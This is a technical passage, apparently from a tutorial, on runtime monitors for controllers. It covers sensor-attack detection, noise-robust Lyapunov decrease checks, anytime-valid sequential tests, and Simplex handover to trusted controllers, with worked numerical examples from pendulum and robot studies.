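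Oyama and Durand study this problem for *Lyapunov-based economic model predictive control*. In each cycle, the controller plans the most profitable operation of a chemical process while keeping the process state inside a sublevel set of V. V can rise and fall within that set during normal operation, so a rise alone is not suspicious.

Their first detection method therefore creates situations where V should fall. At random times, the controller switches for one cycle to a randomly chosen target with its own Lyapunov function. If the measured value of that function does not fall, the method reports a possible attack. The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to know which function the false data must make appear to fall.

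The method can work even if every sensor is compromised, but it does not guarantee detection. False data may happen to show the expected fall in the Lyapunov function, or the process may leave its safe region before the next test. In the reactor simulation, Oyama and Durand tried two attacks. The method detected one, but a one-cycle test would have missed the other with either of two Lyapunov functions.

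Their other two methods bound the damage instead of looking for a fall:

| Method | Reports an attack when | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | V does not fall when it should | None for detection | – |
| Prediction | a measurement differs too much from the model's prediction | The process stays in the safe region for at least one more cycle after an undetected attack begins | The last measurement before the attack was genuine |
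| Redundant observers | two state estimates differ too much | The process stays in the safe region until detection | At least one observer receives only genuine data |

The guarantees for prediction and redundant observers hold because an attack can stay undetected only if the false state is close to the true one. The controller then treats the attack as a larger measurement error and keeps further from the edge of the safe region. Both methods can miss an attack that does not push the process out of that region, and both assume known bounds on ordinary noise and disturbances. For the prediction method, Oyama and Durand explain that a high threshold requires a more cautious operating region, while a low one makes ordinary noise look like an attack.

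Attacks on the actuators complicate the check because the process may no longer receive the commands that the model assumes. *Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* (Oyama, Messina and colleagues, 2022) examines simultaneous attacks on sensors and actuators and finds that only some combinations of detection methods still work. *Integrated cyberattack detection and handling for nonlinear systems with evolving process dynamics* (Rangan, Oyemi and Durand, 2021) covers processes whose behaviour changes over time. Its updated method keeps the state within a larger region, but only for a limited time that an engineer can calculate.

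*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines a monitor for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. The monitor checks every state that could explain the readings, given a noise limit and a maximum number q of falsified channels, and hands over control if any of those states is beyond the threshold. While these limits hold, the true state is among those checked, so the monitor cannot miss a dangerous one.

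This caution causes unnecessary handovers. Two states can fit the same readings if their noise-free readings differ by no more than twice the noise limit on all but 2q channels, because a different set of q channels may be assumed faulty for each state. The noise limit is doubled for the same reason as in the 2η rule. The monitor's ability to avoid unnecessary handovers therefore depends on the noise in deployment as well as the system's design.

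*Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* reviews research that found some attacks on linear systems to be undetectable in principle. It also describes a proposal to compare detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can still do at a given false-alarm rate. By that measure, detectors that accumulate evidence over time did better on industrial test systems than detectors that evaluate each reading separately. The simple decrease check is close to the second kind.

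A controller that keeps updating its model may learn from false data that avoid detection and also fit a different model of the process. It may then adopt that model, which the attacker has in effect chosen, and its later predictions will agree with the false readings. Durand and Leonard (2025) note in *Investigating Resilience of Cyberattack Detection Using Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* that their group's earlier methods did not consider such data.

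## How can the check be made reliable under noise?

A monitor can ignore small rises in V, compare readings further apart in time, average the readings, or collect evidence over many cycles. Each of these reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms or delay. The scalar example shows how large these increases are. As before, V = x², the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each cycle multiplies the position x by 0.9 in the stable system and by 1.02 in the diverging one.

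### Tolerances

A tolerance is a margin that loosens the check, so that the monitor raises an alarm only when the measured V rises by more than τ. At x = 1, the measured V of the stable system changes by −0.19 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. To limit false alarms to 0.1 percent of cycles, τ has to lie 3.09 standard deviations above the average:

τ = −0.19 + 3.09 · 0.27 ≈ 0.64.

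This treats the change as Gaussian, which is accurate enough here.

In the diverging system, the measured V rises by only 0.04 per cycle on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The rise exceeds the tolerance in fewer than 2 percent of cycles, whereas the check without a tolerance detected the divergence in 56 percent. The chance of detection increases as x grows. Roughly half of diverging runs trigger an alarm within 17 cycles, by which time the distance from the goal has grown by 40 percent.

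A tolerance τ that suits one state may not suit another. At x = 2, the same τ lets through about five times as many false alarms, because squaring magnifies sensor errors far from the goal. At the goal itself, the measured V fluctuates by only about 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.64 hides almost any real increase in V. An engineer can let τ grow with the measured distance from the goal.

### Longer windows

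Comparing readings ten cycles apart works much better at x = 1. Over ten cycles, the stable system moves from 1 to 0.35, while the comparison still includes only two sensor errors. The formula for the one-cycle check, with a¹⁰ in place of a, gives a false-alarm probability of about 2 in a million. The diverging system moves from 1 to 1.22, and the check detects it 94 percent of the time.

The window delays detection. If a stable system suddenly starts to diverge, the window still contains cycles from when it was stable, so even with a perfect sensor, the comparison first shows a rise after nine cycles of divergence.

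A longer window also helps little near the goal, where V can barely decrease further. At x = 0.1, the ten-cycle comparison still raises a false alarm 38 percent of the time. The comparison therefore also needs a tolerance, or a region around the goal where the monitor does not check for a decrease.

### Filters

A filter, most commonly a moving average, combines several readings into one estimate with less noise. If the monitor checks whether a ten-reading average of V rises from one cycle to the next, it raises the same alarms as it would by comparing each reading with the one from ten cycles earlier. Each new average adds the newest reading and drops the oldest, so it rises exactly when the newest reading is higher than the one it replaces.

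Comparing the averages of two separate blocks is better. If the monitor averages ten position readings and then the next ten, the error in each average has a standard deviation of 0.03. Starting from x = 1, the check then misses the divergence about 4 times in 100 million, but it needs 20 readings. It also works only if the position does not swing between positive and negative within a block, since those values would cancel in the average.

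| Check, starting from x = 1 | False alarms, a = 0.9 | Divergence caught, a = 1.02 | Time for one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive readings | 24% | 56% | 1 cycle |
| Successive readings, tolerance 0.64 | 0.1% | under 2% | 1 cycle |
| Readings ten cycles apart | 0.0002% | 94% | 10 cycles |
| Averages of two blocks of ten | practically none | over 99.99% | 19 cycles |

Many controllers use an *exponential filter*, which moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading. With a fraction of 0.2, the noise falls to a third, but the estimate lags. While the stable system approaches its goal, the estimate settles at 1.8 times the true position. If the system starts to diverge at x = 1, the estimate keeps falling from 1.8 for ten more cycles before rising.

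### Guarantees for bounded errors

If an engineer can bound the errors, a proof can replace the probabilities. A system is *input-to-state stable* if its distance from the goal satisfies

‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(w),

where w is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The term β shrinks to zero as k grows, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The effect of the starting state therefore dies out, and small disturbances cause only small lasting deviations. A matching Lyapunov function may rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance explains:

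V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ −α(‖xₖ‖) + σ(‖wₖ‖),

where α and σ are also increasing functions that start at zero.

Sensor errors count as disturbances when the controller acts on the readings. Suppose that the controller applies u = −0.1y, where y = x + e is the reading and |e| ≤ 0.1. The next position is then 0.9x − 0.1e, and adding up the effects of all past errors gives

|xₖ| ≤ 0.9ᵏ|x₀| + 0.1.

A guarantee can state that the system converges to within some distance of the goal, such as 0.1. Yaremenko and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their learner, but it covers only disturbances to the system and assumes exact measurements.

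The same calculation supplies an alarm threshold. The next reading is 0.9y plus the difference between two sensor errors, so the monitor can raise an alarm when

|yₖ₊₁| > 0.9|yₖ| + 0.2.

As long as the error bound holds, this check never raises a false alarm, even at the goal. If the position grows by 2 percent per cycle, the check is certain to detect it once |x| exceeds 3.25. A check that ignores the proved rate of decrease and only flags rises of more than 0.2 is not certain to detect it until |x| exceeds 20.

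A *measurement-robust certificate* constrains the action rather than the next reading. The action must lower V at every state that could have produced the current reading. Suppose the goal is at 0, an action u moves the position from x to x + u, and the measurement error is at most 0.2. If the reading is 1, the true position is between 0.8 and 1.2, and any u between −1.6 and 0 brings it closer to the goal. If the reading is 0.1, the true position may be −0.1 or 0.3, and no single action brings both closer. An engineer can therefore require the decrease only outside a region around the goal.

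Gaussian errors have no strict bound. An engineer who treats four standard deviations as the limit will see an error exceed it about once in 16,000 cycles, or every five minutes at 50 cycles per second.

### One bound for the whole run

That example shows why error rates per cycle are misleading. At 50 cycles per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per cycle produces an average of three false alarms per minute. At any fixed rate above zero, a false alarm becomes almost certain if the run is long enough. The engineer needs a limit on the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, which a *sequential test* can provide by accumulating evidence from cycle to cycle.

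In a random system, the weakest form of the claim to test is that V is a supermartingale, so it never rises in expectation. Suppose that V never changes by more than b in one cycle, and let ΔVₖ = V(xₖ) − V(xₖ₋₁). The monitor starts with M₀ = 1 and updates

Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ · (1 + λΔVₖ/b), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

M behaves like the money of a gambler who bets a fraction λ of it on a rise in V. It grows when V rises, shrinks when V falls, and never becomes negative. If the claim is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. This remains true if λ changes from cycle to cycle, as long as the monitor chooses it before seeing the next reading.

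The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. If the claim is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, by *Ville's inequality*. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. The gambler's expected money is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 1/α is p, the expected money is at least p/α, so p is at most α. The bound holds however long the run lasts, which makes the test *anytime-valid*.

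With b = 1, λ = 0.5 and a steady rise of 0.2 per cycle, each cycle multiplies M by 1.1. M passes 100, the alarm level for α = 1 percent, after 49 cycles. Reducing α to 0.01 percent raises the alarm level to 10,000 but only extends the delay to 97 cycles.

Random changes make the choice of λ harder. Suppose V rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 otherwise, which again averages a rise of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, a rise multiplies M by 1.5 and a fall halves it, so M shrinks over a long run and the monitor will probably miss the fault. With λ = 0.2, M grows slowly and typically needs about 230 cycles to reach 100.

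### The anytime-valid monitor for barrier certificates

Two papers from October 2026 use this idea to build runtime monitors. Cao and colleagues test whether the expected value of a barrier function B ever rises. They need no model of the system, but they assume that B and the controller stay fixed during a run and that the monitor receives the exact state.

They avoid the need for a bound b. B is never negative, so it cannot fall by more than its present value, and the factor 1 + λΔB stays nonnegative if λ ≤ 1/B. They choose λ within this limit from two running sums, one of recent changes in B and one of their squares. If the first sum is negative, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the first sum divided by the second, up to a fixed cap, so a steady rise leads to larger bets than an erratic one. Older changes count less, by 8 percent per cycle in the experiments. Without this discount, the first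 sum would equal the total change since the start, and an early fall could hide a recent rise.

The decision boundary can also vary over a run of K cycles. The monitor raises an alarm in cycle t if

Mₜ ≥ a^(K−t)/α,

where a is a patience parameter (unrelated to the a of the scalar example). If a is above 1, early alarms need stronger evidence, and the total false-alarm probability stays at or below α. If a is below 1, early alarms need less evidence, but the guarantee weakens. For α = 5 percent and K = 400, the paper compares three settings on a system with a valid certificate. The observed rate is the highest for any of 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs from each:

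| Setting | Alarm level, start to end | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,092 to 20 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Constant | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Impatient | 7.4 to 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |

The tests also included two invalid certificates. One had been valid for an oscillator until an extra random push began in cycle 100. The other was a neural network trained together with a controller. With the constant boundary, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for 82.1 percent of starting states with the oscillator's certificate and 79.0 percent with the neural network. The oscillator never became unsafe in its million runs, so its alarms showed only that the certificate no longer applied.

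A simpler test, run for comparison, always sets λ to 1/B, so M equals B divided by its starting value and the monitor raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times that value. This test has the same false-alarm guarantee, but it exceeded the 5 percent rate for only 18.1 and 24.0 percent of starting states. If B starts at 0.1, for example, the alarm is raised only when B reaches 2, although a value of 1 is enough for a state to be unsafe.

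Evidence takes time to build up, and with the neural-network certificate, M needed about 300 cycles to reach the alarm level. In another test, a vision-language-action model controlled a simulated robot arm in 180 runs with faults, such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. The test used an α of 10 percent and the impatient boundary, which guarantees false alarms in at most 27 percent of runs. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 runs with faults and in none of 30 runs without a fault. In some runs, the arm left the permitted workspace within 35 to 39 cycles, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

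Stopping the arm at the alarm prevented fewer exits from the workspace when the boundary was more patient. Without a stop, the arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 runs. With a stop, it left in 19 runs under the impatient boundary, 40 under the constant one and 65 under the patient one.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to each run separately because M restarts at 1. An engineer can cover N runs with one guarantee by using α/N for each.

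### What carries over to Lyapunov functions

The test requires only that B is never negative and that its expected value never rises, and a Lyapunov function for a random system has both properties. One of the paper's test cases uses B = x² for a system in which the expected value of x² strictly falls everywhere in the safe set except at zero. The comparison test also works with a Lyapunov function V. An envelope check that raises an alarm when V reaches 20 times its starting value has a total false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent.

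Most Lyapunov conditions require V to fall by a stated amount. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore add the required fall to each change in V before they bet on it. They then divide the result by a limit on the largest possible loss, so that every score is at least −1. If V must fall by 0.005 but falls by only 0.003, the corrected change is +0.002 and counts as evidence against the certificate.

This makes the test stricter about the certificate but not necessarily about the system. In the paper's example of a robot walking towards a target, a slight slope raises the chance of slipping and, where it is steepest, cuts expected progress from 0.005 to 0.00375 per step. The robot still gets closer on average, but it violates the certificate.

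The monitor must also stop betting wherever the certificate doesn't guarantee that V falls in expectation. In the earlier example with random pushes, the expected value of V falls only when |x| is above 0.23, so λ must be zero closer to the goal.

Giacobbe and colleagues found that a violation in one part of the state space can disappear in an average over the whole run. They simulated a building whose heating lost 8 percent of its effect, which broke the condition in about a quarter of the measurements. A monitor that weighted all past scores equally detected the violation in none of 50 runs, while one that gave more weight to scores from similar states detected it in all 50, with a median delay of 3,043 measurements.

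They also prove a limit on the delay. If the expected score is at least ε in every cycle and no score exceeds 1, a monitor that always bets ε/2 raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − q within

(8/ε²) · ln(1/(αq))

cycles. For ε = 0.2, α = 1 percent and q = 5 percent, this is about 1,500 cycles, or 30 seconds at 50 cycles per second. Halving ε makes the limit four times as long.

### Sensor noise can break the test

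Neither paper's guarantee covers sensor noise. Cao and colleagues leave partly observed systems to future work. In one test by Giacobbe and colleagues, the controller underestimates a building's temperature by up to 3 degrees, but the monitor receives the true temperature.

Sensor noise matters because each reading is used in two successive differences. Suppose V stays at 10 and each reading is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. After a reading of 9, the next is 9 or 11, so the measured V rises by 1 on average. The measured V is therefore not a supermartingale, although the true V is.

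A rule that bets only after a reading of 9 cannot lose. With b = 2 and λ = 0.5, M grows by half whenever an 11 follows a 9, which happens in a quarter of all cycles. Twelve such events take M past 100, so the false alarm comes after about 48 cycles on average. Every run eventually raises a false alarm, although the test was supposed to limit false alarms to 1 percent.

The effect depends on how the monitor chooses λ. The method that weights scores from similar states could have this problem, because past scores that started from a reading of 9 are never negative, so they would lead to larger bets there. Cao and colleagues' rule tends to bet after high readings, when the measured V is more likely to fall. Under that rule, independent noise would mostly shrink M and delay true alarms.

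One repair is to use *disjoint pairs* of readings. The monitor computes one change from readings 1 and 2, the next from readings 3 and 4, and so on, so each sensor error affects only one change. If the errors are independent and shift the measured V by the same amount on average in both readings of a pair, the expected measured change equals the expected true change, and Ville's inequality applies again.

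The monitor must choose λ before the first reading of each pair, or it could again bet only after low readings. It therefore can't use the limit λ ≤ 1/V, because computing that limit from a noisy first reading would allow larger bets when the reading is low. The engineer instead needs a fixed bound b on the largest measured fall, including sensor errors. If the measured change D is Gaussian with a known standard deviation s, the monitor can use the factor exp(λD − λ²s²/2) without such a bound, because the factor's expected value is at most 1 whenever D's average is zero or negative.

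Using disjoint pairs discards every second change, so the steady rise of 0.2 that took 49 cycles to detect now takes 98 readings. Comparing readings further apart within each pair can recover some of the lost sensitivity, as it did with the ten-cycle window.

Errors that persist from cycle to cycle, such as those from a partly hidden object in a camera image, can still make one pair correlate with the next. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation takes 44 cycles to fall below 0.01. Leaving a gap of that length between pairs removes most of the correlation, but with a 20-millisecond cycle the monitor can then measure only about one change per second.

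## What should the system do when the check fails?

An alarm changes nothing until a person or a program responds to it. Each possible response requires something beyond the monitor itself:

| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Log and warn | A person who can act in time |
| Reject the action | A check before the action takes effect, and a substitute action |
| Correct the action | Equations for how the action changes V, and a solver that finishes within the cycle |
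| Change the goal | Other acceptable goals, and a V for each |
| Hand over control | A trusted controller that can recover from the present state |
| Retrain later | Recorded states, and time before the next run |

A warning needs the least equipment, but it works only if the person who receives it can act on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit's altitude warning and the instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

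Retraining helps only later runs, as it did with Yu and colleagues' simulated drone.

The monitor can reject an action only if it checks the action before the system executes it. The system then needs a substitute, which can be the learned controller's next-best action, if that passes the check, or an action from a fallback controller. CALF uses its fallback controller for one cycle at a time.

### Correcting the action

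Instead of discarding an action, a program can look for the smallest change that makes V fall fast enough. This is easiest when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, because dV/dt is then linear in u as well. If u_L is the learned controller's action, the *control-Lyapunov quadratic program* is

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² + pδ² over u and δ,

subject to ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αV(x) + δ and δ ≥ 0,

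with u inside the actuators' limits. Here α sets how fast V should fall, δ is the *slack*, and p is the penalty for using slack.

When the 1-kilogram pendulum passes the bottom at 2 radians per second, V is 2 joules. With α = 0.5 per second, V must fall at 1 watt, but friction removes only 0.4 watts. The network outputs a push of 0.5 newton-metres, which would add 1 watt. With no slack, the program replaces the push with a braking torque of 0.3 newton-metres, the smallest change that meets the requirement.

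The slack δ is necessary because sometimes no available action can make V fall fast enough. Near a turning point, at 0.1 radians per second and 4.9 joules, V would have to fall at 2.45 watts. That takes a torque of about 24 newton-metres, but the motor can deliver only 2. Without δ, the program would have no solution and return no action. Adding δ ensures that there is always a solution, but it lets V fall more slowly than required, or even rise if δ exceeds αV.

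The solver can also use slack when it does not need to, because a small violation may cost less than a large change to the action. In the example at the bottom of the swing, the result depends on the penalty:

| Penalty p | Slack δ | Torque | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 W | brakes with 0.30 N·m | falls at 1.00 W |
| 1 | 0.32 W | brakes with 0.14 N·m | falls at 0.68 W |
| 0.1 | 1.14 W | pushes with 0.27 N·m | rises at 0.14 W |

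In the last row, V rises even though the motor could have fully met the requirement. An engineer should therefore log δ every cycle and treat a value above αV as a failed check.

Sources disagree on how smooth such corrections are. Hobbs and colleagues, whose tutorial covers the same kind of program for barrier functions, consider smooth output one of its main advantages over switching between controllers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) object that small fluctuations in the state can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly, making the actuators chatter. The pendulum shows how both can be right. At the bottom of the swing, a small error in the measured speed barely changes the correction. Near the turning point, with p = 100, the program brakes with the full 2 newton-metres at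 a speed of +0.1 radians per second and applies the full torque in the opposite direction at −0.1. Sensor noise could then reverse the motor's torque from one cycle to the next.

Jäger and colleagues raise two other problems. If the action does not enter the equations linearly, the optimisation is no longer a quadratic program and its worst-case running time is hard to bound. Several constraints may also conflict, so that no action satisfies them all.

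### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex architecture*, a trusted controller takes over completely when the check fails. An untrusted controller normally runs the system while the trusted one, usually simpler and slower, stands by. A monitor selects which of them acts in each cycle. Engineers originally developed the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). Hobbs and colleagues use *run time assurance* as the wider term, which also covers programs that correct a controller's actions.

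The safety argument depends on the trusted controller and the monitor, so an engineer can retrain or replace the untrusted controller without repeating the proof, which suits neural networks well.

The system must hand over to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the same 2-newton-metre motor must balance the pendulum upright. If the pendulum is at rest and leans more than about 12 degrees, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's, and no controller can stop the fall. A monitor that waits for 15 degrees would correctly detect the problem, but too late for the trusted controller to prevent the fall.

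The switching threshold follows from the trusted controller's region of attraction. Let V be a Lyapunov function for the *trusted* controller, and let c be a value for which the whole sublevel set V ≤ c lies in the region where V is proved to fall. Let R be the most that V can rise in one cycle from any state in that set, under any action the actuators can produce. If V(xₖ) ≤ c − R, then

V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ V(xₖ) + R ≤ c,

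whatever the untrusted controller does. The trusted controller can therefore still take over at the next measurement. So the monitor should hand over as soon as

V(xₖ) > c − R.

Once the trusted controller takes over, it lowers V, and the state never leaves the set. If a reading of V can be too low by η, the threshold becomes c − R − η. If the monitor needs one extra cycle to finish the check, the threshold drops by another R.

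For the hanging pendulum, the trusted controller can switch the motor off, which brings the weight to rest from any energy below 19.6 joules. At that energy the speed is at most 6.3 radians per second, so a 2-newton-metre motor adds at most 0.25 joules in 20 milliseconds. A threshold of 19.3 joules is therefore safe if the readings are exact. Below it, the learned controller may raise and lower the energy freely. The Simplex monitor is an envelope check and requires no evidence that V falls under the learned controller.

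Nesti and colleagues built such a monitor for a rotary inverted pendulum, whose pole swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. A neural network with 769 parameters balances the pole in cycles of 4 milliseconds. The trusted controller is a linear rule with a quadratic V, scaled so that the estimated region of attraction is V < 1. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when V reaches 1 or when the network's output arrives late. Late output is a concern because the slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds, almost the full cycle.

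This design does not subtract R from the threshold. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one cycle ahead, but they omitted this prediction to save computing time. They argue that the true region of attraction is much larger than the estimate. In simulations that started on the estimate's boundary, with the pendulum's parameters varied by 5 percent, they found no state from which the trusted controller failed. The problem also never arose in their experiments. This is reasonable evidence for one laboratory device, but it does not replace the margin.

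### Dwell time and hysteresis

After a recovery, the monitor must decide when to return control. Returning it too soon can be dangerous even if both controllers are stable. In the earlier example, where two stable modes alternated every two cycles, the state moved further and further from the goal because each switch came while it was still moving away.

A minimum *dwell time* in each mode prevents this, and an engineer can calculate one from the two Lyapunov functions. Suppose that each mode multiplies its own function by at most ρ < 1 per cycle, and that at any state the two functions differ by at most a factor μ. A switch can then raise the relevant value by a factor μ, and n cycles in the new mode multiply it by at most ρⁿ. The values shrink from one switch to the next if μρⁿ < 1, or

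n > ln μ / ln(1/ρ).

The required dwell time depends heavily on the choice of function. For the matrix system and its mirror image, the function V = xᵀPx from the matrix equation gives μ ≈ 90 and ρ ≈ 0.996, so the dwell time is about 1,200 cycles, or 24 seconds. The function W = x₁² + 10,000x₂² gives μ = 10,000 but ρ ≈ 0.82, so 47 cycles are enough.

This calculation does not apply directly to a Simplex system, because nobody has shown that the untrusted controller is stable. In a Simplex system, the threshold c − R keeps the state in the sublevel set however often the system switches controllers, but the state may never converge. The untrusted controller can drive V up to the threshold, the trusted one can bring it back down, and this cycle can repeat forever. If V stays near the threshold, the system may also switch controllers every few milliseconds, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can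 wear out actuators.

*Hysteresis* prevents these rapid changes by using a lower threshold for the return. Nesti and colleagues' monitor switches to the trusted controller at V = 1 and returns control to the network only at V = 0.1. If the trusted controller lowered V by 5 percent per cycle, each recovery would last at least 45 cycles. In their recorded test, a push unbalanced the pole while the network was in control, the trusted controller brought it back near upright, and the network resumed control.

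The system can also avoid abrupt switches by applying a weighted average of the two controllers' actions. Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting actions can then cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged action may steer straight at it.

### What the handover costs

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) show the drawback of a long dwell time in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a study of a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They trained one controller by reinforcement learning on recorded drives and made a deliberately bad version of it by stopping the training early. The trusted controller steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

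They estimated its region of attraction from 1,190,700 simulated runs. Within the region they accepted, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. Since it can travel 0.05 metres in one control cycle, they set the distance limit for the handover at 0.631 metres, using the same subtraction as c − R. The longest recovery took 12.45 seconds, and they used that as the dwell time.

On a simulated square track, with 30 runs per controller, the results were:

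| Controller | Furthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Learned, fully trained | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Simplex with the fully trained controller | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Simplex with the badly trained controller | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

The Simplex versions met the 1-metre requirement, which neither learned controller did alone. But they were hardly faster than the trusted controller, and they strayed further. The dwell time probably explains much of this. During the 12.45-second dwell time, the robot covers about 6 metres at 0.5 metres per second. That is most of a side of the track, so after a handover at one corner, the trusted controller stays in control almost until the next. On a gently curved track, where the fully trained controller rarely had to be overridden, Simplex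 kept almost all of that controller's speed.

Both Simplex versions also exceeded the 0.681-metre maximum estimated from simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulated paths had not covered. The safety requirement still held, but a region estimated from samples provides no guarantee for situations outside those samples. The researchers also ran the version with the badly trained controller on a real robot and published a video but no measurements.

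### Choosing among several trusted controllers

A trusted controller with a larger region of attraction can take over later, and several trusted controllers may together cover more states than one. The 2026 paper by Jäger and colleagues builds on this idea. A program computes offline the states from which each candidate controller can recover, separately for different path curvatures. This took about 100 minutes per candidate. During operation, the monitor considers only the curvatures ahead.

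In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to. If that state lies in the region of at least one backup controller, the monitor accepts the action and stores the qualifying backup with the fastest guaranteed recovery. Otherwise, the backup stored in the previous cycle takes over. During recovery, the monitor may switch only to a faster backup, once the state enters that backup's region, so the number of switches is finite.

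In simulations that used the same equations as the offline analysis, predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of the path in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed its steering for three seconds in each. Using two candidates allowed the robot to stray 0.44 metres on average before the handover, a small gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres allowed by each candidate alone.

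On a real robot with similar faults, the same prediction was far too short. The table gives the largest distance from the path over three circular tracks, with a control cycle of 50 milliseconds:

| Cycles predicted ahead | Slower candidate | Faster candidate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

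The offline equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the true R was much larger than the calculated one. Predicting 15 cycles ahead restored safety, but the researchers found this number by trial, not by proof. With a ten-cycle prediction, each candidate controller stayed within the limit when used alone, but the combination broke it three times, each time when control switched directly to the faster candidate.

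In a final test, a network trained to imitate a human driver followed an urban route with a 12-cycle prediction. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The trusted controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, compared with 12.45 seconds in the earlier design. The decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

The shorter interventions are possible because this monitor has no dwell time. It returns control when V, computed for the active candidate, falls below a fraction of its certified limit. Jäger and colleagues justify this by treating V as a common Lyapunov function, which would make any switching pattern stable. However, that requires V to decrease while the learned controller is running too, and they do not show that it does. The rule for accepting actions can guarantee only that the robot remains recoverable,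 provided the predictions are accurate.

### Changing the goal

A robot that cannot safely reach its present goal may be able to reach a nearer one. The navigation monitor by Xiong and colleagues (2022) is an early example of this approach. A planner plots a series of waypoints through a field of hazardous zones. The learned V measures progress towards whichever goal the robot has, so each intermediate goal has its own sublevel set around the robot's present state. If V never rises, the robot stays inside that set on its way to the goal.

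The monitor encloses each set in a circle on the map and looks up the radius in a precomputed table. At each step, it tries goals along the line between two waypoints and discards those whose circle touches a hazardous zone. It then picks the remaining goal with the largest circle, because small circles make the robot slow.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four robots and three sizes of map. One baseline was a reinforcement learner with a penalty for entering hazardous zones. The other was *constrained policy optimisation*, a training method that limits violations directly. Both received waypoints from the same planner. On the largest map, with 128 hazardous zones, the shares of 100 runs that ended in a zone or at the goal were:

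| Robot (state variables) | Monitor: in a zone / at the goal | Penalty: in a zone / at the goal | Constrained: in a zone / at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot (2) | 3% / 97% | 83% / 15% | 84% / 14% |
| Point robot (14) | 6% / 94% | 45% / 9% | 33% / 0% |
| Car (26) | 2% / 98% | 98% / 2% | 38% / 0% |
| Quadruped (58) | 8% / 92% | 44% / 10% | 59% / 0% |

Without the planner, the penalty-trained quadruped entered a zone in only 9 percent of runs, but it never reached the goal. A low violation rate can mean that a robot hardly moves. The monitor's caution also slowed its quadruped, which took an average of 880 steps to reach the goal, compared with 505 in the few successful runs of the penalty-trained one.

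The difference in safety is large, but the comparison does not isolate the monitor's effect, because the published results do not include a test of the same learned controller following the planner's waypoints with the monitor switched off. The circles are not guaranteed, because V met the conditions in only 97 to 99.7 percent of sampled transitions and the program estimates each radius with a numerical search that can miss the furthest point.

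The path-tracking studies of 2025 and 2026 compute a region for a simple trusted controller instead of the learned one, and they add tests on real robots. Yu and colleagues' 2024 work uses failed checks to repair the learned function.

### When false alarms trigger a handover

A false alarm interrupts the task if it triggers a handover, but not if it is only logged. At three false alarms per minute, the rate in the earlier example, the learned controller runs for an average of 20 seconds before one occurs. If each handover lasts 12.45 seconds, as in the first path-tracking study, the trusted controller runs 38 percent of the time even though nothing is wrong.

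An engineer can reduce unnecessary handovers by having the system respond differently depending on which check fails. Noise can easily make the decrease check fail, so that failure might only produce a log entry or a corrected action. The handover can then depend on the envelope check, which noise affects only when V is close to the threshold.

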